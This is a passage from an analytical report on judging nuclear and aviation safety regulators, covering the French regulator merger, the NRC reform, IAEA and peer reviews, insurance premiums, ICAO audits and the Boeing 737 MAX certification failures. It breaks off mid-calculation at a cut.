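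France could manage with few rules of its own partly because the United States had already written so many. It also saw that changing rules had delayed American construction, and tried to avoid the same problem. Even if French reactors were as safe as American ones, that would not show that a country can do without detailed rules, because France benefited from those the United States had written.

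The borrowing has continued in other forms. The NRC and the French regulator exchange technical information by agreement, and both countries have accepted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The heads of national regulators meet in an international association. In 1999 Lacoste started an association of western European regulators, which sets common reference levels for safety. When one regulator learns from an incident, the other may act on the lesson too. This makes reactors safer but the two regimes harder to tell apart.

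Societies may share a custom because one copied it from another. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who pointed it out. Two countries that copy each other provide less evidence than two that developed separately, and this comparison had only two cases to begin with.

### The French merger

Both regimes have recently changed, so evaluators can compare each country with its own past. Before ASN and IRSN merged into ASNR in January 2025, ASN made the decisions and IRSN supplied most of the technical advice.

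The government wanted quicker decisions because it planned to build six new reactors, the first by 2035. The National Assembly rejected the merger in 2023, then approved it in 2024 by 260 votes to 259. Lorino (2024) sets out the case against the merger in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*.

Stopping a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about €1.2 million a day, so whoever makes that decision is under pressure. Lorino argues that experts in a separate organisation can assess the danger more calmly, and that their published opinion makes it harder for the regulator to give way. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in safety-related pipes at its Civaux plant, and it eventually had to shut 16 reactors because of the problem. Annual nuclear output fell to 279 terawatt-hours, from an average of 380 in 2016–2019. Another discovery like this would show whether ASNR's experts can still give unwelcome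 advice.

The law leaves the separation of expertise from decisions to ASNR's internal rules. It requires ASNR to publish its expert findings together with the decisions they concern, but allows exceptions. French nuclear operators normally study the effect on safety before a major reorganisation. According to Lorino, the government did no thorough study of this kind before its own reorganisation.

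Supporters of the merger said it would remove delays between the two bodies. The industry minister, Roland Lescure, added that safety sometimes requires a quick decision. Lorino accepts that simpler paperwork would do no harm, but doubts that paperwork causes most of the delay, since tests and technical studies take time no matter who employs the experts.

Lorino's defence of the old system is weaker. He says it had proved itself through 20 years without a serious incident, but France accumulated about 1,150 reactor-years in that time. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length rules out only accident rates above about 1 in 380 reactor-years. His warnings about ASNR also concern what its leaders could do under the new arrangements, not anything they have done.

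A later evaluation could test those warnings with records from both sides of the merger:

- how long technical reviews took, by type and difficulty
- how often the authority's decision was less strict than its experts had advised
- what share of expert opinions it published, and how soon
- how many experienced specialists left
- how many automatic shutdowns and other hard-to-conceal events occurred

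Reviews that never needed a formal opinion from IRSN could serve as a comparison group for speed. If reviews that used to involve both bodies became faster while the others did not, the merger would be a likely cause. But speed alone is a poor measure, because a review can also become faster by being less thorough. To check for this, outside experts could re-examine a random sample of files from before and after 2025.

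The comparison between expert advice and regulatory decisions is the most urgent to protect. Before the merger, disagreements between the experts and the regulator were recorded in documents sent from one organisation to the other. Within ASNR, the two sides could settle a disagreement in a meeting without creating such a record. Unless ASNR keeps the experts' original advice, nobody will be able to tell later whether their influence declined.

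### The reform of the NRC

In the United States, President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. He also ordered it to cut its advisory committee on reactor safety to the minimum required by law. Bredimas and Nuttall had described this committee as a second check on every licensing decision. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners.

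By late 2026, the NRC had cut baseline inspections and raised its threshold for recording a finding. The order's deadline for the final regulations was November 2026, so no reactor has operated under all the new rules long enough to show their effect on safety.

By Lévêque's criteria, the NRC has probably become less independent of the president. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure safety. Supporters of the reform can cite Lévêque's own criticism that the agency was slow and its rules were costly to produce.

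For existing plants, the most useful baseline is a long series of events that do not depend on inspectors' effort, such as scrams, failures of safety equipment and self-revealing findings. The NRC should keep recording them under the old definitions alongside the new ones. Even then, a large change would take years to become apparent. Detecting a doubling takes about 68 events, and accident precursors averaged 7.4 a year from 2015 to 2024:

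68 ÷ (7.4 + 14.8) ≈ 3 years of data before the change and 3 years after it

Detecting a 50% rise would take more than ten years of data both before and after a change. The NRC's assessment of its inspection changes, due by December 2028, will have less than three years of data from after the changes, so it could easily miss a serious decline in safety.

For new reactors, an evaluator would need to know what licence reviews achieved before the reform. The NRC could record each design flaw its staff found in past applications, how serious it was, how many hours the review took and whether the applicant changed the design. Comparing these records with later reviews would show whether the agency still finds the same kinds of problem. Fewer flaws could mean weaker reviews or better designs, so a separate team would need to review some of the new applications without a deadline to see what the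 faster review had missed.

France and the United States can't serve as comparison groups for each other's reforms, because both governments changed their regimes at almost the same time to speed up nuclear projects. If safety declined in both countries, a comparison between them might show no difference.

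## Reviews by foreign regulators, industry peers and insurers

Most countries have one nuclear regulator, and the people qualified to judge it usually work for the regulator itself, the companies it regulates, or a regulator abroad. Governments therefore ask foreign regulators to examine the national one, a practice called peer review.

Sweden asked for an outside review of its nuclear regulator after an incident at the Barsebäck plant in July 1992. A safety valve opened by mistake, and the escaping steam broke up insulation, which partly blocked the inlet of an emergency cooling pump. Morimoto and Sawada (2021) write in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* that the head of the regulator saw this as a failure of its own safety reviews and pressed the government to have outsiders assess its competence. The review team included former NRC executives, people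 from nuclear regulation in France and Finland, and Swedish specialists in aircraft safety. They judged the regulator's work to be high quality but found that many of its procedures were unwritten. In response, the regulator set up a quality management system.

Foreign reviewers can compare a regulator with others they know, but they share much of its training and many of its assumptions. Before 1992, no country's safety reviewers had considered that debris might block the pumps in this way. A foreign team visiting Sweden in 1991 would probably have missed the problem too.

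### The 2014 mission to France

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has organised reviews of national regulators under its current scheme, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), since 2006. The reviewers compare a country's laws and regulator with the IAEA's safety standards, which member states need not adopt. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Republic of France* (2014) shows how a mission works.

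France requested the mission in January 2012. The regulator, ASN, first assessed itself against the standards and drew up a plan to correct the weaknesses it found. It sent this material to the reviewers about seven weeks before they arrived. Mark Satorius of the NRC led 22 regulators from 17 countries on a two-week visit in November 2014. They interviewed staff at ASN and other bodies, accompanied inspectors, visited sites including the Nogent nuclear plant, and watched a national emergency exercise. ASN had about a day to comment on the draft before the reviewers completed it.

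For each finding, the team had to cite the paragraph of the standards on which it was based. A recommendation marks a necessary improvement, a suggestion marks a desirable one, and a good practice is something other countries might copy. France received 16 recommendations and 30 suggestions. The main recommendations were to:

- let ASN inspect everyone with responsibility for safety, wherever they work, since its powers stopped at the operators' own sites
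- ensure that nobody could veto ASN's safety decisions
- secure enough staff and money for ASN as its workload grew
- complete ASN's internal management system and audit the technical reviews that IRSN carried out for it

ASN's own plan already covered many of the team's points, so the mission mainly checked known problems rather than searching for unknown ones. The foreign team's support still gave ASN a stronger case to put to the government for more money and wider powers, which ASN could not grant itself.

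Seven regulators returned to France in October 2017. The IAEA's *IRRS follow-up mission to France* (2017) counts 14 of the 16 recommendations and 26 of the 30 suggestions as closed, or 87 percent of the total. ASN's *"IRRS" international audit mission* (2017) acknowledges that work was still under way on some of these. The government had given ASN new powers of inspection and enforcement. Most of the remaining work concerned staff, money and guidance documents.

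The 87 percent figure measures how much of the advice France followed, and it gives a missing guidance document the same weight as a possible veto over safety decisions. It also can't be used to rank France against other countries. The IAEA warns against judging a regulator by its number of findings or comparing those numbers between countries.

### Japan before Fukushima

In June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident, an IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). André-Claude Lacoste, then head of the French regulator, led ten regulators from nine countries on a six-day visit. The three headline findings in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) were all favourable. The first was that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety.

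According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, NISA was part of the agency within the economy ministry that planned Japan's energy supply. The 2007 review team nevertheless called NISA "effectively independent" of that agency. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety first in any conflict, and suggested only that future legislation might reflect NISA's independence more clearly.

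The team also had the impression that NISA overruled operators instead of listening to them. Parliament's inquiry after the accident found almost the opposite. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, NISA told operators that they did not need to consider a total loss of power at a plant, then asked them to write the justification. A six-day visit based on interviews and official documents was unlikely to uncover this, and even the inquiry had to use its legal powers to get the evidence.

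The reviewers did notice some serious weaknesses. Japanese rules did not cover accidents worse than those a plant was designed for, so operators' preparations for them were voluntary. The team responded with a suggestion, the milder kind of finding, that NISA continue to develop its approach. It also criticised the unclear division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, and the practice of moving staff to new jobs every two or three years. It found that Japan was slow to learn from foreign incidents unless something similar had happened at home. One example was debris clogging a cooling system, a danger that the incident at Barsebäck had revealed 15 years earlier.

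The criticisms in the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, were mostly right, but a reader at the time would not have concluded from them that the regulator was in trouble. After the Fukushima accident, the warning seemed stronger than it had been. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) said that the IAEA had already called for an independent regulator in 2007, but the review team had accepted that NISA was independent.

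Japan then did little about the findings. The head of NISA who had received them left his post the following month, and in July 2007 an earthquake damaged the large Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, which kept the staff busy for years. IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up mission after about two years. NISA invited one for February 2010, asked in November 2009 to postpone it, and had sent no new invitation by the time of the accident, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the Japanese government's accident inquiry. An official told the inquiry that there was general agreement to wait until NISA was confident it could respond to the earlier findings.

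The IAEA reviews only regulators that invite it, so a regulator that has made little progress can put off the visit that would reveal this. Japan also limited the scope of its 2007 mission by leaving out the IAEA's requirements for emergency preparedness, which eight other countries had included in theirs. These choices may have been more informative than the mission's report, and an evaluator can find them without waiting for an accident. But a late follow-up alone is weak evidence that a regulator has made little progress, since France's follow-up came almost three years after its mission.

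The next full mission went to Japan in 2016. A Japanese regulator who assisted the team said the 2007 mission had raised the same problem with inspections and that Japan had never acted on it, according to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). This time there was a follow-up, in January 2020. World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* quotes that mission's leader as saying that Japan had made considerable progress.

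Even a tougher team might have missed the danger from tsunamis, because the countries under review also help write the standards. Before the accident, the IAEA was drafting new guidance on flood hazards. The government inquiry found that the draft included part of a tsunami assessment method that Japanese civil engineers had developed and that operators in Japan already used widely. If that method underestimated the danger, comparing Japanese practice with the new guidance would not have revealed the error.

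### The European stress tests

After Fukushima, the European Union organised "stress tests" of nuclear plants, in which Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. The tests examined the plants more directly than an IAEA mission does. Each operator had to show how its plant would cope with earthquakes and floods more severe than it was designed for, with a long loss of electricity or cooling water, and with damage to the core. Each national regulator checked the answers and wrote a report. Experts from other countries then reviewed the report and visited some of the plants.

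The reviewers asked the same questions about every plant, so they could count weaknesses across Europe. The European Commission reported in October 2012 that 54 of the 145 reactors checked fell short of current standards for calculating earthquake risk, and 62 fell short for flood risk. National regulators nevertheless found no technical reason to close any plant. Results like these are also evidence about regulators, because if many plants under one regulator share a weakness, the regulator probably had not required them to correct it.

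In France, ASN extended the tests to all nuclear facilities and added questions about subcontractors. It also carried out 38 targeted inspections, which took 110 working days on site. It then required EDF to create a "hardened safety core" that would keep a plant's basic safety functions working in extreme conditions, with a protected water supply and an extra diesel generator. Physical changes like these are easier to verify than improvements to a management system.

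The IAEA team that visited France in 2014 found no unresolved issues from the Fukushima accident, although it noted that planning for the first phase of an emergency outside a plant did not account for severe accidents with an uncontrolled release of radiation. The team still concluded that France had taken appropriate action and had begun to do more.

Courtesy may explain such mild wording, because reviewers are guests and their own regulators will later be reviewed. The group of people involved is also small, and those who expect to meet again have a reason to be polite. Lacoste, who led the 2007 mission to Japan, headed ASN until 2012, and Tomoho Yamada, NISA's liaison officer for that mission, was one of the reviewers in France in 2014. This doesn't show that either man was lenient.

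### Operators judging operators

The nuclear industry also reviews itself. INPO, the American utilities' own monitoring body, sends teams that include staff from other utilities to watch people work at a plant for about two weeks. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the utilities' chief executives hear how one another's plants have done.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why competing companies accept peer review. A serious accident at any nuclear plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so well-run companies have a reason to put pressure on badly run ones. A chief executive whose plant does badly is also embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion matters most.

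One of Rees's cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's directors that senior managers were to blame, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO had identified a bad plant before the NRC acted, which supports the use of peer review. But its pressure led to new management only after the regulator had closed the plant, so the example doesn't show that peer review can work without a strong regulator.

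The fear of shared blame also gives the industry a reason to keep bad ratings secret. Secrecy may make staff more candid with reviewers, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with low ratings later have more serious events. INPO could let independent researchers make that comparison without naming the plants. A Japanese industry body wrote in 2008 that American plants owed much of their improvement since the 1990s to INPO, but it used INPO's methods in its own reviews, so it was not neutral.

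INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), dates from 1989, three years after Chernobyl. In autumn 2008 it reviewed the head office of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant. According to the government inquiry, the reviewers found five areas that needed improvement, including safety culture. The head office had no written policy on safety culture, and employees disagreed about what the term meant.

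TEPCO responded by adopting seven principles of safety culture, distributing a booklet about them and running training sessions. WANO returned in October 2010, five months before three of TEPCO's reactors melted down, and graded the company's progress in five areas from A to C. Safety culture received an A, the grade for problems that were solved or soon would be, and the other four areas received a B.

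Like the count of closed recommendations in France, the grade measured whether the organisation had responded to advice. It may have been accurate, since WANO had asked for a clear policy that employees understood and TEPCO had produced one. But neither measure could show whether managers would spend money to guard against an unlikely danger.

### What insurers' premiums reveal

An insurer has more reason than a fellow operator to judge plants accurately, because it loses money if it charges dangerous ones too little. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which covered damage outside the plants, set premiums in the 1980s. The premium depended on a reactor's size and location. After two years of operation, the insurer could also cut the premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent according to the reactor's safety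 record. The utilities' own mutual insurer has used INPO's confidential ratings in a similar way, so a poor rating can raise a company's premium.

The average premium was about $800,000 a year. It would have been $640,000 for the safest reactor and $1.04 million for the most dangerous, a difference of $400,000. At Dubin and Rothwell's assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, an 850-megawatt reactor produces $400,000 worth of electricity in about seven hours. The premiums therefore added little to the incentive owners already had to avoid a shutdown.

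The price of insurance should also reveal how likely the insurer thinks an accident is. Dubin and Rothwell assume that running costs took 60 percent of the premium and that a serious accident would cost the insurer about $35 million:

(0.4 × $0.8 million) ÷ $35 million ≈ 0.009 a year, or 1 in 110 reactor-years

They put this at at least 30 times the NRC's estimate, and conclude that insurance was very expensive to administer, that insurers saw much more danger than the regulator did, or both. High costs and caution are the more likely explanation, because at a rate of 1 in 110 a year for each reactor, the roughly 100 American reactors would have had nearly one such accident a year, and they did not. The insurer also held back part of each premium and refunded it ten years later if losses had been low. In 1983 it returned 37 percent of what it had collected in 1973.

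Differences between reactors' premiums are more informative than the average premium, but they are not an independent check on the NRC. The insurer based its safety rating on radiation exposure, significant events, the condition of the containment and the plant's regulatory performance, so it could easily miss a problem that the NRC had overlooked.

Insurers also had no reason to estimate the cost of the worst accidents. The law capped total cover at about $660 million and freed the owner from liability for damage above that. American Nuclear Insurers provided only the first $160 million. The rest would have come from a charge of up to $5 million on every reactor owner after an accident, whoever had caused it. This gave the utilities a financial stake in one another's safety, much as Rees describes, but the charge did not depend on how careful each company had been.

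Dubin and Rothwell modelled how utilities would respond if those with safer reactors paid less for insurance. With a maximum charge of $5 million, a 30 percent discount for installing a new safety system would lead utilities to install it only about two months sooner. With a charge of $65 million, the discount would shorten the wait from 3.58 years to 1.65. These results come from a model of profit-maximising companies, not from observed behaviour, but they suggest that insurance affects safety only if the sums are large.

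### Audits of aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee aviation. Its auditors examine eight areas, including laws, licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. They combine the results into a percentage called effective implementation, which ICAO's *Indicator Catalogue 1.001* defines as a measure of a country's capacity to oversee safety and its compliance with ICAO's provisions.

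Unlike the IAEA's missions, ICAO's audits are compulsory for member states. By the end of 2010, ICAO had audited 93 percent of its members, whose airlines carried 99 percent of air traffic, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It later reported an average score of 61 percent, and about 100 states scored above it. Because every state answers the same questions, the scores can be compared in a way that the IAEA's findings can't.

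The FAA does its own assessments of aviation authorities in countries whose airlines fly to the United States. It rates a country Category 1 if the authority meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't add new services to the United States. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. The penalty gives governments a strong reason to correct faults, but an evaluator can learn little from a two-grade rating about how the authorities that pass differ.

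ICAO has reported that states with higher audit scores tend to have lower accident rates. Good oversight could explain this, but so could national income. Rich countries can afford more inspectors, and they also have newer aircraft, better airports and better air traffic control.

Barnett's figures for 2000 to 2007 show how misleading this could be. The death risk per 10 million flights was about 0.7 in rich countries and 12.5 in the poorest group. Suppose that ten rich and ten poor states have equal traffic, that eight of the rich states and two of the poor ones have high audit scores, and that the scores make no difference to safety.

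| Audit score | Rich states | Poor states | Average death risk per 10 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 2 | (8 × 0.7 + 2 × 12.5) ÷ 10 = 3.1 |
| Low | 2 | 8 | (2 × 0.7 + 8 × 12.5) ÷ 10 = 10.1 |

The states with high scores appear to be more than three times as safe, although the difference comes entirely from income. Comparing only states with similar incomes would remove this error, but it could hide part of a real effect if flying is safer in richer states partly because they can pay for good oversight.

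Safety comparisons also depend on the accident measure. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the 2012 accident rate was 2.8 per million departures in Northern America and 2.7 in Asia. Yet the United States is in the safest group of countries by Barnett's measure of death risk. ICAO's count includes accidents in which nobody dies, so differences in reporting can affect it more.

A better test would follow states whose scores rose sharply between two audits and compare their accidents with those of states with similar incomes but unchanged scores. It would have to focus on Barnett's third and most dangerous group, because the other two have too few fatal accidents.

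Even this test would provide little evidence of how well an authority approves aircraft designs, because accident statistics usually count a crash against the airline's home country, as with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

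## Accident inquiries and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigators can directly examine how an aircraft's design was approved, whereas national accident statistics provide little information about the authority that approved it. Investigators work backwards from the crash to identify the safeguards that should have prevented it, such as a backup sensor, a safety analysis or a regulator's review, and find out why each one failed.

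The reason for a failure matters more than the failure itself when judging a safety regime. An engineer's mistake probably affects only one aircraft model. But if the regulator missed the mistake because its procedures did not require the relevant analysis, it could miss similar mistakes in every design it approves.

### What one accident can show

Investigators choose a case because it ended badly, so they see a bad practice only where a disaster followed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manufacturers changed a system late in 50 aircraft projects and did not update the safety analysis in 20 of them. One of those 20 aircraft later crashes and investigators find the outdated analysis, but the other 19 do not crash. Even if updating the analysis made no difference to safety, a single crash would have a 40 percent chance of involving one of those 20 projects, so the finding by itself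 is very weak evidence that outdated analyses make crashes more likely.

An inquiry can make up for this by tracing the mechanism. If an updated analysis would have covered the fault that caused the crash, and the rules would then have required a redesign, the omission probably mattered. But this conclusion applies only to that accident. To learn how often the omission leads to a crash, someone would have to examine the other 49 projects, and inquiries rarely do.

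Hindsight bias is also a risk, as it was with the warnings before the Washington collision. Investigators can limit it by judging each decision on what the people who made it knew at the time.

### A system that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which first won approval in 1967. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acts when a sensor on the fuselage measures a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS used only one, so a single faulty reading could trigger it.

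MCAS began as a fairly mild function for unusual turns at high speed. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a stronger version that also worked at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the officials who approved the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

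The FAA allows a system to fail more often if the consequences are less severe. Its limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to "catastrophic" failures, while the limit for "hazardous" ones is 1 in 10 million. Boeing's safety assessment treated an MCAS malfunction as hazardous and met the limit by multiplying two probabilities, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The first was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The second was the chance that the system would fail, which could then be as high as 1 in 10,000:

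1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The reviewers objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Without that figure, the failure rate would have had to be a thousand times lower.

The assessment also relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA.

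One of the certification tests was also milder than an MCAS fault would be. It checked how the aircraft handled after the stabiliser had moved the wrong way for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds.

Boeing analyzed single and multiple failures before it redesigned MCAS, and did not repeat the analysis afterwards. It also assumed that repeated activation would be no worse than a single one. After the first crash, Boeing described these decisions to the FAA and maintained that none had broken the rules. The FAA's review in early 2019 found no violations either. The MAX would therefore have scored perfectly on a measure of compliance.

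### What Boeing employees did for the FAA

The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. This practice, called delegation, goes back to the 1920s. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, cites a 1993 government estimate that such employees did 90 to 95 percent of the FAA's certification work.

Several of Boeing's delegated employees knew about problems with the MAX that the FAA was unaware of. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about its repeated activation. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. The employees raised them inside Boeing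 but did not tell the FAA. The House committee notes that withholding such information did not always break the rules.

The documents that did reach the FAA were hard to use. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about the hazards of MCAS arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

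### The crashes and the estimate between them

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

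On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. In early December its staff estimated that if pilots had these instructions but Boeing never corrected MCAS, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, with 1 pilot in 100 failing to respond properly.

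An FAA safety board in Seattle reviewed the estimate on 11 December. The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying until then. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the FAA's decision as gambling with public safety, and points out that 15 crashes in 30 years means one every two years. That average is correct for the full fleet, but it overstates the predicted risk to the much smaller fleet of early 2019. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, there would be one crash in every 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes the fleet grew from roughly 240 aircraft to 387, and operated for about 110 aircraft-years:

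110 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.01

The FAA's own estimate implied only about a 1 percent chance of another crash in that period. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since a fleet that grows gradually has fewer aircraft-years over its life, but the FAA was not knowingly accepting 15 crashes.

The weakest part of the estimate was the assumption that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to handle the fault. The expected number of crashes rises in proportion to that share, so if 10 in 100 failed, the expected number would be more than 150 over the fleet's life, and the chance of a crash between October and March would be about 11 percent. The Lion Air flights already gave some reason to doubt the assumption. Two crews had faced the fault, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be 2 percent.

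Two flights are very little evidence, especially because investigators looked at the first only because of the second. Neither crew had the FAA's new instructions. Still, the FAA should have tested the assumption before relying on it, for example by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator without warning them about the fault.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told House staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA did not tell the committee which senior officials had known about it. FAA staff had calculated the risk of further accidents, as a good regime should, but it is unclear whether the officials with the most power to act saw the result.

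### Three investigations and their views on delegation

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. A former head of the NTSB chaired it. The House committee's Democratic majority staff conducted a much wider inquiry, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General audited how the FAA had managed the certification.

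| Investigation | What it examined | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Approval of the flight control system | Not unsafe in itself if the FAA oversees it adequately |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | Design, approval and the response to the crashes | Excessive, with inherent conflicts of interest |
| Department of Transportation OIG | The FAA's certification guidance and its oversight of Boeing's delegated staff | Does not ensure that delegated staff are independent enough |

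All three found that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS. In an earlier report, the inspector general put much of the responsibility on Boeing, which had not told the FAA about the scope and possible dangers of its changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The international reviewers added that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers.

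The inquiries disagreed mainly about whether delegation was the cause. The House committee had evidence that Boeing employees doing delegated work had kept information from the FAA. But most aviation authorities delegate, and the FAA had done so for decades while flying became much safer. The FAA's own officials also approved removing MCAS from the manual, which is evidence against blaming delegation alone. Delegating less to Boeing would not have prevented that mistake unless those officials had also known about the redesign of MCAS.

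The evidence for both views is weaker than it may seem. The international reviewers did not assess whether delegation was desirable in general, so their favourable comment is closer to a starting assumption than a finding. The House committee looked for failures in a programme that had already had two crashes, and did not compare it with successful ones. Republicans on the committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A fairer test would compare how many serious errors remained in delegated work and in work the FAA did itself, across a sample of aircraft projects that included many without accidents. It would have to adjust for the difficulty of the work, since the FAA delegates some kinds more than others.

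Inquiries also depend on what the regulator discloses to investigators. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. They also found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, which the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again.

### Judging the people who judge the aircraft

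Downer argues that the FAA would have to delegate even if it had unlimited money, because outsiders lack the practical knowledge of the engineers who build a system. In the late 1980s the FAA handed over nearly all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough to judge the tests.

Even the bird-strike test for engines requires knowledge of the particular design. The FAA sets the birds' speed at 200 knots, but critics want 250 because aircraft often fly faster than 200. The FAA replies that the higher speed could put less stress on the most vulnerable part of the fan blade. The right speed depends on how a particular blade breaks, which the manufacturer's engineers know most about.

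In Downer's account, the FAA judges the engineers more than the aircraft, a practice he calls "second-order regulation". It considers who is competent and honest, and who would report a problem even if doing so delayed the project. Regular contact with engineers also lets FAA staff hear rumours and doubts, so he expected the agency would probably notice if important people had serious concerns about a design.

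The MAX is strong evidence against that expectation, because Boeing's delegated employees had relevant concerns and the FAA did not hear those concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A regulator that judges people needs this information, but the House committee got the survey from a whistleblower.

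Earlier official reviews had mostly dismissed the conflict of interest, on the grounds that manufacturers lose heavily when their aircraft crash. After the DC-10 had several well-known accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, sales collapsed, and McDonnell Douglas eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer thought this argument credible but incomplete, because a manufacturer's survival also depends on selling new designs. Boeing was under intense pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo when it developed the MAX.

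If Downer is right that delegation is unavoidable, an evaluator should ask how well the FAA knows the people it relies on. The FAA could survey delegated employees anonymously every year and publish the results. It could also record how often they report problems directly to the agency, and what happens to their careers afterwards. Very few reports from a large and difficult project would be a reason to investigate.

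### Why accidents cannot rank the FAA and its European counterpart

Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had approved the MAX, which makes the crashes poor evidence that the FAA is worse than EASA. Each authority relies heavily on the other's work when approving aircraft from the other side of the Atlantic, so when a design flaw causes a crash, both have usually approved the design.

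If an analyst blames only the lead authority, which is the FAA for Boeing and EASA for Airbus, any difference between the regulators could equally be a difference between the manufacturers. There are also few relevant accidents. Downer cites figures for 163 major accidents from 1982 to 1991. Investigators identified the cause of 120 and attributed only 15 of those (12.5 percent) to a failure of the aircraft's design or systems. The two MAX crashes involved the same flaw, so they are closer to one event than two for judging design approval.

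The authorities' decisions about the same aircraft are easier to compare. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. The FAA had less excuse for waiting, since it had studied the MCAS fault in detail and had its own estimate of the risk. However, grounding an aircraft early is not always right. The early decisions look good partly because the second crash had the same cause as the first. A fair comparison would include cases in which an authority grounded an aircraft and later found no serious fault.

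The FAA (2022) lists three MCAS problems that it had to address before the MAX could return to service: the system's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021 with mostly the same requirements, but it explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning and temporarily banned autopilot use in certain high-precision landings. These differences suggest that EASA did some independent analysis, though they do not prove that its conditions were safer.

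If the two authorities reviewed some designs separately, an evaluator could even estimate how many flaws both had missed. Suppose the FAA finds 20 flaws in a design, EASA finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. EASA has found half of the FAA's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws:

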